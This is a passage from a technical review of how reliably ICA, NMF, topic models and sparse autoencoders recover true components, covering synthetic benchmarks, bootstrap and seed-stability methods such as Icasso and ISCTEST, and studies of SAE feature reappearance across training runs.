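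Calhoun and colleagues replied that changing a rectangle's size changes more than sparsity. A component's values come from both the rectangle and the background. With medium and large rectangles, their distribution has two peaks and is close to Gaussian in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. In their default settings, Infomax and FastICA expect one peak and heavy tails. Calhoun and colleagues therefore drew independent components with the same distributions, added a very large rectangle, and measured the Amari index for four algorithms:

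| Algorithm | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax, set for heavy tails | 0.023 | 0.743 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| FastICA | 0.038 | 0.146 | 0.310 | 0.018 |
| Infomax, set for light tails | 0.950 | 0.114 | 0.026 | 0.976 |
| ICA-EBM | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.009 | 0.015 |

The very large rectangle is the least sparse case, yet default Infomax and FastICA do best on it. When the default setting of Infomax is reversed, it succeeds on the large rectangles and fails on the small and very large ones. ICA-EBM, which adapts to the distribution, does well on all four. The simulated failures therefore came from a mismatch between the components' distribution and the one the algorithm assumed, and sparsity does not explain them.

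What ICA finds in real brains is less clear. Calhoun and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with the wedges, and they agree that the algorithms can separate some components that are not strictly independent. Daubechies and colleagues also tried a more flexible algorithm, which recovered the independent rectangles but did poorly on fMRI data. Calhoun and colleagues reply that other flexible algorithms have since outperformed Infomax and FastICA on fMRI data.

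### Small synthetic tests of SAEs

The small test by Song and colleagues used 16 true features, three active at a time, which were random directions in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs of the correct size reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true directions, and standard SAEs of the same size, which use the L1 penalty, reached 0.63.

The lower figure means the standard SAE recovered almost nothing. In eight dimensions, 16 random directions would score about 0.6 against the true ones, because the best pairing always finds some similar pairs. The test may also have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues drew the true activations from a Gaussian distribution, so about half were negative, and a standard SAE can't represent negative activations.

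During training, the MCC between runs rose and fell with the MCC with the truth, and the two ended at similar values. Song and colleagues therefore propose agreement between runs as a substitute for the truth where nobody knows it. The two measures diverge when the SAE has the wrong size:

| True features | SAE features | MCC with the truth | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
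| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the first row to surplus features. Several SAE features can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones. The scoring also contributes, because the MCC averages over the smaller of the two sets. The comparison with the truth therefore covers only the 80 best-matching features, whereas the comparison between runs covers all 160. A score of 0.95 thus means that the true features are somewhere in the dictionary, but a user who doesn't know the truth can't tell them from the surplus features.

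In the second row, the SAE is too small to hold all the true features, and both measures fall. Song and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery. This fits their simulations but can't be a general rule, because PCA runs agree perfectly even when they don't recover the true components.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the data from smaller portions of its dictionary, which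 encourages general features to come first.

When all true features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained roughly 70% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Random directions in 100 dimensions practically never come that close, so chance matches do not inflate these counts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

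The next test used frequencies that varied from about three in a million observations to six in a hundred, since features in real networks also differ greatly in frequency. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other designs recovered 7 to 9%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not reflect the difference in recovery.

The large differences in how often features activate help explain how an SAE can reconstruct so well while recovering so few true features. In this simulation, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all activations, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. A feature active three times in a million observations contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction loss, so minimizing that loss does little to make the SAE learn it.

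The two studies agree more than a reader would expect from their headline figures. When all features were equally frequent, TopK succeeded with both twice and 32 times as many features as dimensions. Its failure therefore came from unequal frequencies, not from greater size or overcompleteness. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect when they divided 800 true features into ten groups of unequal frequency and trained an SAE with only 80 features. A group twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many SAE features, and the SAE recovered the rare groups poorly.

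The comparison is less informative for the other designs, because the two studies did not test the same ones. The scoring also differs, since Korznikov and colleagues count features above a threshold and Song and colleagues report an average.

### Larger benchmarks

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a synthetic dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. The features vary in frequency and are partly correlated. Two thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend an SAE with only 4,096 features, because they expect real networks to have more features than any SAE.

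No SAE design fully recovered the true features. A follow-up, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), reports MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79 for 35 SAEs of five designs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used F1 to measure how well each SAE feature detects the true feature closest to it. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that are detected. The best SAEs reached 0.88, while logistic regression trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the most frequent features. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not fully extract.

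Here too, better reconstruction didn't guarantee better features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, subtracting each from the input before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data best, but their MCC and F1 were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data even better but recovered the true features less well, apparently because they had learned to exploit accidental overlaps between feature directions.

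The ranking of designs depends heavily on the simulation. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did reasonably well on SynthSAEBench but recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' test, likely because the true features in that test are more crowded. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest neighbor is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, compared with roughly 0.35 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made activation strengths more variable, the standard L1 SAE had the best MCC.

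Researchers can also use data with known components to test the scores they apply to real SAEs. Chanin recreated three tests from SAEBench, a widely used evaluation suite, on the synthetic data. One, sparse probing, trains a classifier on a few SAE features and measures how well it detects a concept. Its results mostly rose with the MCC. But when the classifier could use 16 SAE features, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so the test hardly separated good SAEs from mediocre ones.

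Another test, Spurious Correlation Removal, starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, for example between gender and profession. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the SAE features linked to the irrelevant attribute are switched off. Chanin included an artificial SAE with perfect features and perfect activations, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 features were switched off instead of the usual 10, the test's correlation with the MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. A researcher working only with a real model could not have noticed this directly.

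### When the truth comes from the method's own assumptions

In all these SAE simulations, the data are sums of fixed directions with sparse activations, which is what an SAE assumes. Success shows that the method works if its assumptions hold, but is little evidence that they hold in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not correspond to single directions, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. They also had to choose settings such as the number of features and the strength of their correlations without knowing the right values for a real model.

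Failing such a test is more informative than passing it, but it also has limits. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a best case and argue that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This is convincing only if the benchmark is no harder than a real model in other respects, such as how crowded the features are or how much their frequencies vary. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. Their results show that SAEs can fail even when the hypothesis is true, but can't rule out that it is also false for real networks.

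One way to avoid this circularity is to study a complicated system that people designed for another purpose and fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up games and analysed the results as neuroscientists would analyse recordings from a brain.

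Jonas and Kording used NMF to split the processor's activity during Space Invaders into six components, which they compared with 25 known signals inside the chip. Two components followed the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the processor, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. In a study of the brain, such matches would usually count as good evidence that the components are meaningful.

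The matches are real, but Jonas and Kording learned little from them about how the chip computes. An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions. NMF did not reveal this hierarchy. A component that follows the clock is also unsurprising, since the clock drives activity throughout the processor.

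Jonas and Kording give several reasons for the poor result. Booting a few games uses only part of what the processor can do, and NMF cannot find nonlinear relations or a hierarchy. The first problem is easier to fix in a language model, because researchers can run it on almost any text. The other two also apply to a standard SAE, whose decoder is linear and whose features form a flat list.

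## Repeated runs and resampled data in ICA, NMF and topic models

Nobody knows the true components of a real brain recording or newspaper archive, but researchers can rerun a method and check which components reappear. Unlike PCA, most ICA and NMF algorithms and the usual methods for fitting topic models start from random values and improve them step by step, so two runs on the same data can produce different components.

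### Icasso

Icasso is a software package that measures how reliably ICA components recur. Himberg and Hyvärinen first described it in *ICASSO* (2003), and Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito (2004) presented it to brain researchers in *Validating the independent components of neuroimaging time series via clustering and visualization*.

Runs can disagree for algorithmic or statistical reasons. An algorithm may get stuck in a poor solution, or the data may allow several solutions that are about equally good. Rerunning the algorithm on the same data with new starting values reveals either problem. But even an algorithm that always found the best solution would give somewhat different components for a different sample of data. To estimate this statistical error, Icasso uses the bootstrap, which draws observations at random with replacement from the original data to make a new dataset of the same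 size.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run ICA many times, each time with new starting values, a new bootstrap sample, or both. Fifteen runs with 20 components each give 300 estimates.
2. Apply every estimate's unmixing weights to the original recordings, and compute the absolute correlation between each pair of the resulting signals.
3. Treat each estimate as its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. Stop at a chosen number of clusters, usually the number of components per run.
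4. Compute a quality index for each cluster.
5. Represent each cluster by its centrotype, the estimate most similar to the cluster's other members.

The quality index is the average similarity inside the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other estimates. For a cluster C, with |C| members and |C′| estimates outside it, this is

I(C) = (1/|C|²) Σ σᵢⱼ (i and j in C) − (1/(|C||C′|)) Σ σᵢⱼ (i in C, j outside)

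Suppose two estimates have a similarity of 0.9 and form a cluster, and a third estimate outside the cluster has similarities of 0.2 and 0.4 with them. The average similarity within the cluster includes each estimate's similarity of 1 with itself, so it is (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 1)/4 = 0.95. The average similarity between the cluster and the third estimate is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.30. The index is the difference between the two averages, 0.65.

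The outsider, as a cluster of one, would score 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, which is higher than the score of the pair that recurred. The index therefore has to be read together with the size of the cluster. After 15 runs, a component that recurs every time should have about 15 estimates in its cluster.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried Icasso on two minutes of magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity. The two most stable components came from eye movements, the third from the heartbeat, the fifth and sixth from biting, and the seventh from a digital watch. The fourth kept its high rank whenever they repeated the analysis, but they knew of no physiological explanation for it. The biting components became less reliable when the researchers changed the function that the algorithm optimises, so components that reappear with a new random seed may still depend on the settings.

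The number of clusters is also a matter of judgement. Three standard criteria gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters for the same set of estimates, and Himberg and Hyvärinen leave the choice to the user.

### Stable components that are not brain activity

A watch can produce a perfectly stable component, so stability alone doesn't show that a component comes from the brain. *RELICA* (Artoni, Menicucci and colleagues, 2014) added dipolarity as a further criterion for electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. A small patch of cortex active in synchrony produces a voltage pattern close to that of a single current dipole. A component's dipolarity is the percentage of its scalp pattern that the best-fitting dipole explains.

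Artoni and colleagues analysed recordings from 14 people doing a memory task. For each person, they ran ICA on 150 bootstrap samples and grouped the estimates into 71 clusters, matching the number of recording channels. They called a component reliable if its quality index was above 95% and its dipolarity above 85%. On average, 15 of the 71 components passed both thresholds.

In the recording that Artoni and colleagues describe in detail, interference from the 60 Hz mains supply had a quality index above 96% but low dipolarity. Two other components had low quality indices, although their scalp patterns fitted a dipole well in almost every run. The researchers suggest that these may be real brain sources that were noisy or only active some of the time, and recommend looking for them in other people before discarding them. Across all recordings, the two measures were only loosely related (R²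 = 0.25), so neither could replace the other.

The choice of what to resample also matters. Neighbouring time points in an EEG are very similar, so a sample of single time points contains a close match for nearly every moment of the original recording, and the clusters look tighter than they should. Artoni and colleagues instead drew whole trials of the memory task. By the same reasoning, a bootstrap of a language model's activations should draw whole documents, since neighbouring words share a context.

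Artoni and colleagues also discarded every run in which two components landed in the same cluster, because they thought the algorithm had probably failed to converge. Discarding these runs is sensible if the aim is to find good components, but the remaining runs agree with each other better than a user's next run is likely to agree with them.

Stability also depends on the algorithm. On the same recordings, the median quality index was about 90% for Infomax and 81% for FastICA, and about a fifth of the FastICA runs did not converge. A component's low index under FastICA may therefore be due to a weak algorithm.

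### A significance test across people

The 95% threshold is a convention, and Artoni and colleagues say that such thresholds are difficult to set. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) replaced it with a significance test in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*. They run ICA separately on data from different people, or from different sessions with one person, and test whether the components are more similar across datasets than expected by chance. On the page for the test's code, *ISCTEST*, Hyvärinen suggests splitting the data in two if there is only one dataset.

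The null hypothesis is that different people's results are unrelated, either because ICA failed and returned a random rotation of the data or because their brains really do have unrelated patterns of activity. Unrelated patterns can still be somewhat similar by chance, especially in brain scans, where neighbouring points have similar values. The test therefore has to estimate how large chance similarities are.

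Let γ be the correlation between a component from one person and a component from another. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar approximate its distribution under the null hypothesis by

γ² ~ Beta(1/2, (ñ − 1)/2), where ñ = 1 / (average of γ² over all pairs)

The number ñ acts as the effective number of independent data points. Smooth patterns produce larger chance correlations and therefore a smaller ñ. One can compute the average of γ² under the null hypothesis directly from the observed values, without simulating random rotations, because rotations leave the sum of the squared correlations unchanged. Genuine matches also raise this average, which makes the test more conservative.

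The test then builds clusters with at most one component from each person. A false cluster is a worse error here than a wrong member in a true cluster, so the test is stricter about creating clusters than about adding to them. For new clusters it uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false cluster below, say, 5%. For components added to an existing cluster, it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of added components that don't belong.

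These corrections are strict, but a match can be significant without being close. With ten people, 48 components each and an ñ of 250, a component's best match in another person passes the 5% test at a correlation of about 0.31. SAE researchers who count only matches above 0.7 require much closer agreement, but a fixed threshold does not account for how similar unrelated components would be.

In simulations with permitted error rates of 10%, false clusters appeared in about 10% of trials in many settings, and in up to 15% when the noise had heavy tails. The false discovery rate stayed below 10%. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar then analysed scans of ten people at rest. With 5% error rates and a strict rule for adding members, the test found 36 clusters containing 149 of the 480 components. Some clusters matched known networks, such as the motor and auditory areas, but few included components from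 more than half of the people.

The low share may reflect real differences between brains. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar also suggest that each run of ICA finds only some of the components the data could support, so a component present in two people may be found in only one of them. They add that the test does not distinguish brain activity from artefacts, which also form consistent clusters.

Using the test on SAEs poses two problems. First, the test assumes that one person's components are uncorrelated with each other, as FastICA ensures, but the directions in an overcomplete dictionary can't all be at right angles. An SAE version would therefore need a different null distribution. Second, fifteen runs with 131,072 features each would produce nearly two million estimates and about two trillion pairs to compare. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar save memory by storing only each component's best match in every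 other dataset, and an SAE version would need a similar shortcut.

### NMF: grouping the samples or comparing the components

In genomics, the most influential stability test for NMF compares how different runs group the samples, not the components they find. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, applied NMF to the activity of thousands of genes in tumour samples. They assigned each sample to its most active component, which gives k groups for k components. For each run, they built a connectivity matrix with a 1 for every pair of samples in the same group and a 0 for all other pairs. The consensus matrix is the average of these matrices over many runs, typically 20 to 100. If the grouping is stable, nearly all entries in the consensus matrix are close to 0 or 1.

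Brunet and colleagues summarise the matrix in one number, the cophenetic correlation. They treat one minus each entry as the distance between two samples and build a tree by merging the closest samples first. The tree distance between two samples is the height at which they join the same branch. The cophenetic correlation is the correlation between the tree distances and the original ones, and it equals 1 if all runs agree.

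The cophenetic correlation can also equal 1 when the runs disagree. Suppose ten runs split three tumours into two groups. Tumours A and B are together in four runs, A and C in three, and B and C in three. The distance between two tumours is the fraction of runs that separate them, so the distances are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7. The tree joins A and B at height 0.6 and adds C at 0.7. It reproduces all three distances, so the correlation is 1, even though the most common split occurred in only four of the ten runs. Exact ties like these are unlikely with dozens of samples, but the coefficient still measures how well a tree fits the consensus matrix, which is not quite the same as agreement between runs. It therefore helps to look at the matrix too, or to compare the coefficient with its value on permuted data, as in *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models*, a study of human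 tumours grown in mice.

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on 38 bone marrow samples from patients with two main types of leukaemia, one of which has two known subtypes. With two components, NMF separated the main types the same way on every run, apart from two samples that most methods misplace. The self-organising map, a competing method, switched between two splits, one of which appeared in about 70% of runs. With three components, NMF also separated the subtypes. With four, it found another group that was just as stable but whose biological meaning was unclear.

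In a second dataset, of 34 childhood brain tumours, the groupings were stable with two, three and five components but not with four. With five components, one group consisted almost entirely of a known subtype and contained seven of that subtype's nine samples. Neither the self-organising map nor ordinary hierarchical clustering had isolated that subtype.

*Non-Negative Matrix Factorization for the Analysis of Complex Gene Expression Data* objects to the whole procedure because it assigns each sample to its strongest component, although NMF allows a sample to contain several at once. Two components could produce four kinds of samples: those with the first, the second, both or neither. Assigning samples by their strongest component hides these differences. The problem would be worse for an SAE, where dozens of features are active on every input and the strongest may account for little of the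 input.

In *Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression*, Wu and colleagues (2016) avoid the assignment step by comparing the components directly. Their method, staNMF, is to run NMF repeatedly for each candidate number of components and prefer numbers for which the runs agree. A later application, *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions*, defines the instability score as the average dissimilarity between all pairs of dictionaries. To compare two dictionaries, it either matches their components with the Hungarian algorithm or uses a score similar to the Amari index, so staNMF resembles how SAE researchers now use the MCC.

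Wu and colleagues applied staNMF to images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos and obtained 21 spatial patterns. These resembled a map of the embryo that biologists had made by destroying cells with a laser. Correlations between genes within six of the patterns reproduced 10 of the 11 links in a well-studied gene network. The matches to the laser map and the network are separate evidence that the patterns have biological meaning, which agreement between runs could not have shown.

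### Topic models: comparing lists of words

Analysts usually read a topic as a list of its most probable words, so Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham (2014), in *How Many Topics?*, compare these lists instead of whole distributions. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both. Greene and colleagues compute it for the first word of each list, then for the first two words, and so on to depth t, and take the average:

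AJ(R, S) = (1/t) Σ |R_d ∩ S_d| / |R_d ∪ S_d|, for d = 1 to t

In one of their examples, the top words of one topic are album, music, best, award and win, and those of another are sport, best, win, medal and award. The complete lists share three of seven distinct words, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.43. When the index is computed on the first one, two, three, four and five words of each list, the values are 0, 0, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.43, and their average is 0.15. The average better reflects how different a music topic and a sport topic are.

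Greene and colleagues measured stability mainly to choose the number of topics. They fit one model to all the documents and one to each of many random subsets, matched each subset's topics to the full model's with the Hungarian algorithm, and averaged the similarities. Because the full collection contains every subset, high agreement is weaker evidence that the topics would recur in new documents than the same agreement between models fit to two separate halves.

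Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, used a similar measure to compare LDA with newer neural topic models. In content analysis, people sort texts into categories by hand, and if an analyst sorts the same texts differently on a second reading, there is little reason to trust either result. Hoyle and colleagues apply the same standard to topic models.

Their measure of similarity is rank-biased overlap (RBO). At each depth d it takes the share of the top d words that two lists have in common, and it gives greater depths less weight:

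RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ |R_d ∩ S_d| / d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

Here p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p puts more weight on the first few words. The distance between two topics is 1 − RBO. The total topic distance between two runs is the average distance between their topics after the best one-to-one matching, so 0 means that matched topics rank words identically. Applying the same measure to each topic's ranking of documents shows whether runs agree on which documents contain the topic.

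Hoyle and colleagues fitted LDA, in an implementation called MALLET, and four neural models to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of bills from the US Congress. They varied the vocabulary and the number of topics, which gave 16 conditions, and ran every model ten times in each. The average distances for 50 topics and a vocabulary of 15,000 words were:

| Model | Words, bills | Words, Wikipedia | Documents, bills | Documents, Wikipedia |
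|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA (MALLET) | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| SCHOLAR | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| SCHOLAR+KD | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| D-VAE | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| CTM | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

LDA had the most stable word rankings in all 16 conditions. Its lead was smaller for document rankings, where CTM, which uses embeddings from a pretrained language model, sometimes equalled or beat it. Even LDA's document distances are high. They aren't directly comparable with the word distances because the lists rank different things, but they are a reason to check activations separately from components, as Nelson and colleagues do for SAEs.

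Hoyle and colleagues varied both the seed and the training settings across these runs, drawing the settings at random because users have no reliable way to find the best ones. When they fixed the settings at reasonable values and changed only the seed, the neural models became more stable, though LDA was still more stable in most conditions. Part of the large gap in the table is therefore due to the neural models' sensitivity to their settings.

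A high distance between runs also doesn't always mean that a topic's subject has changed. In one LDA topic about storms, words such as "tropical", "hurricane" and "winds" stayed near the top in all ten runs. The corresponding D-VAE topic began with similar words in one run, but in the most distant run its top words included "dvorak", "dissipation" and "southeastward". A reader would label both D-VAE versions as weather. They count as the same component if the user only needs a label, but not if the user needs an exact measurement.

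Hoyle and colleagues also looked at 35 papers from 2019 to 2022 that proposed new neural topic models. None compared the models' stability, meaning whether a second run would return the same topics. Six reported how much their other scores varied between runs.

### Combining runs

Repeated runs can also improve the components. Himberg and Hyvärinen suggest using the centrotype or the average of a tight cluster as a more reliable estimate than any single run provides. Hoyle and colleagues tested a version of this by pooling the topics from ten runs, clustering them by the similarity of their word and document rankings, and averaging each cluster into one topic. They measured how well the documents' main topics matched the documents' human-assigned categories.

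The combined model beat the median run in 97% of 400 comparisons across different models, datasets, numbers of topics and measures of agreement. It always beat the worst run and often beat the best. The averaging did not use the human categories, so this is good evidence that clustering the runs removes some real error. Clustering takes ten times as much computation, which matters little for LDA but a good deal for a large SAE.

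### Why components recur or fail to recur

A component that returns with new seeds isn't an accident of one starting point. One that returns in bootstrap samples doesn't depend on a handful of observations, and one that returns in other people isn't a quirk of one recording. These checks don't rule out an error that all the runs share. Every run uses the same model and usually the same preprocessing, and every recording made near a power supply contains mains interference. A stable component can also be a mixture of sources. Artoni and colleagues point out that this may be the case when a stable component has low dipolarity, because ICA could not separate the sources.

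A single component can be useful without being stable, although Hoyle and colleagues call stability necessary, but not sufficient, for a useful content analysis. Rare components are at a disadvantage in the bootstrap, because a component active in only three independent observations will be missing from about 5% of the samples. A real source may also have a direction that the data can't determine, as with two Gaussian signals in ICA. Each run then returns a different pair of components from the same plane, so one should check whether unstable components together span the same subspace in each run before discarding them.

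## Repeated training runs of sparse autoencoders

SAE training also starts from random values, and researchers have reached different conclusions about how much two runs have in common. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how they trained their SAEs and measured similarity between runs.

### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Every run processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their features under a strict matching rule that compares both encoder and decoder vectors. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

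In Paulo and Belrose's nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

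Features that recurred in more runs had better explanation scores on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had good explanations, so a single run can miss features people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

### Why Song and colleagues found more agreement

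Song and colleagues also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. The table shows the MCC between runs for six of the seven designs they compared. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

| SAE design | Pythia-160M, 16,384 features | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
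| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Part of the difference from Paulo and Belrose comes from the measure, since the MCC gives partial credit to poor matches and doesn't test the encoder. Testing the encoder can greatly change the result. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied matching rules with and without an encoder test to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another run, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule that included the encoder test.

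The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Paulo and Belrose report a mean similarity of 0.72 for features whose two matchings agree and 0.33 for the rest, so their average over all features must be below 0.72. These means may include encoder vectors, which the MCC ignores, but the SAEs of Song and colleagues probably did agree with each other more closely than those of Paulo and Belrose.

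Song and colleagues probably found higher agreement than Paulo and Belrose partly because they tried several sparsity settings for each design and reported the one with the highest MCC. For TopK on Pythia, this was k = 20, the smallest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as k rises and as the dictionary grows, and their own dictionary was twice as large as Song and colleagues'. Training length can't explain the difference, because agreement rises with longer training and Song and colleagues used only 500 million tokens.

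The share of features that recur across training runs can differ widely even on the same layer of the same model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M. At k = 64, 64% of the features had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs, compared with 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256. Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer with 16,384 features, and fewer than 10% of the features in their ordinary TopK SAEs had such a match. Readers can therefore learn little about a language model from the percentage of shared features unless they also know how the SAE was trained.

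High similarity seems to reflect similar content. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how alike the explanations of matched features were. Pairs with a similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3, with 20 pairs in each group.

### How often each feature returns

Two or three runs can't show whether a particular feature usually recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the seventh layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each and k = 64. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. Dividing this count by 95 gives the feature's reappearance probability:

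p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / 95

They call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52% of the features were stable, 10% were unstable, and the mean p̂ was about 0.75. This mean is also the expected share of features that match between two runs. It is higher than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, partly because this matching rule ignores the encoder.

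Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features matter by switching off random sets of each. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

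Explanations of unstable features often concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while those of stable features more often concern phrases or a word's role in a sentence. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones.

Frequent features are more likely to recur, but frequency is a poor predictor of whether a particular feature will. In Song and colleagues' Pythia SAEs, the average similarity of matched pairs rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of features to 0.96 for the most frequent. But Paulo and Belrose found many frequent features without a counterpart. Lim and colleagues found that in a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one was more frequent 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

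Six statistics from a single run, including frequency, raised this to 87%. The best single statistic, at 82%, was crowding, the average similarity between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M also worked on larger Pythia models and, less well, on GPT-2. This could save researchers many training runs, although training the predictor still requires one set of repeated runs.

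### Different axes in the same subspace

A feature may fail to recur because it was noise, or because the next run described the same part of activation space with other directions. Suppose one run learns three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The features in the second set are also at right angles to each other and span the same three-dimensional space. Yet no feature in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so all six would count as unshared. If the activations within this space are not sparse along any particular axes, the data give no reason to prefer either set. ICA has the same problem when two of the signals are Gaussian.

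Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable features fill similar regions in different runs. If these features were pure noise, the regions should differ. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well in other runs.

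These unstable features effectively fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable features fill about 620. A subspace this large is not hard to reproduce, since all the runs learn from the same activations. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the unstable features are not pure noise, but weaker evidence that each one is a rotated version of something in another run.

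Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first group almost perfectly on every run. The features matched to the second group reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar between runs than expected by chance. An arbitrary choice of axes may not fully explain the low rate. If one run learned four evenly spaced features in the plane, any feature in the plane from another run would be within 45 degrees of one of them, close enough to pass the threshold of 0.7. The low rate therefore suggests that many of the learned features in this group lay outside the plane, and they may have been surplus features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

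A further complication is that Lim and colleagues found features in crowded regions recurred more often than isolated ones. They had expected crowded regions to be unstable, because an SAE could divide such a region in many ways. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03, so the matches were not just chance neighbours. A crowded region can therefore have well-determined axes, and any freedom in choosing axes must depend on something other than crowding.

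Training may also produce alternative dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAE loss has many local optima, where training can stop. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* describes how the features an SAE has already selected change what remains to be reconstructed, and hence which features are useful next. Two runs that select different features early can then end with different dictionaries.

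### TopK, ReLU and dictionary size

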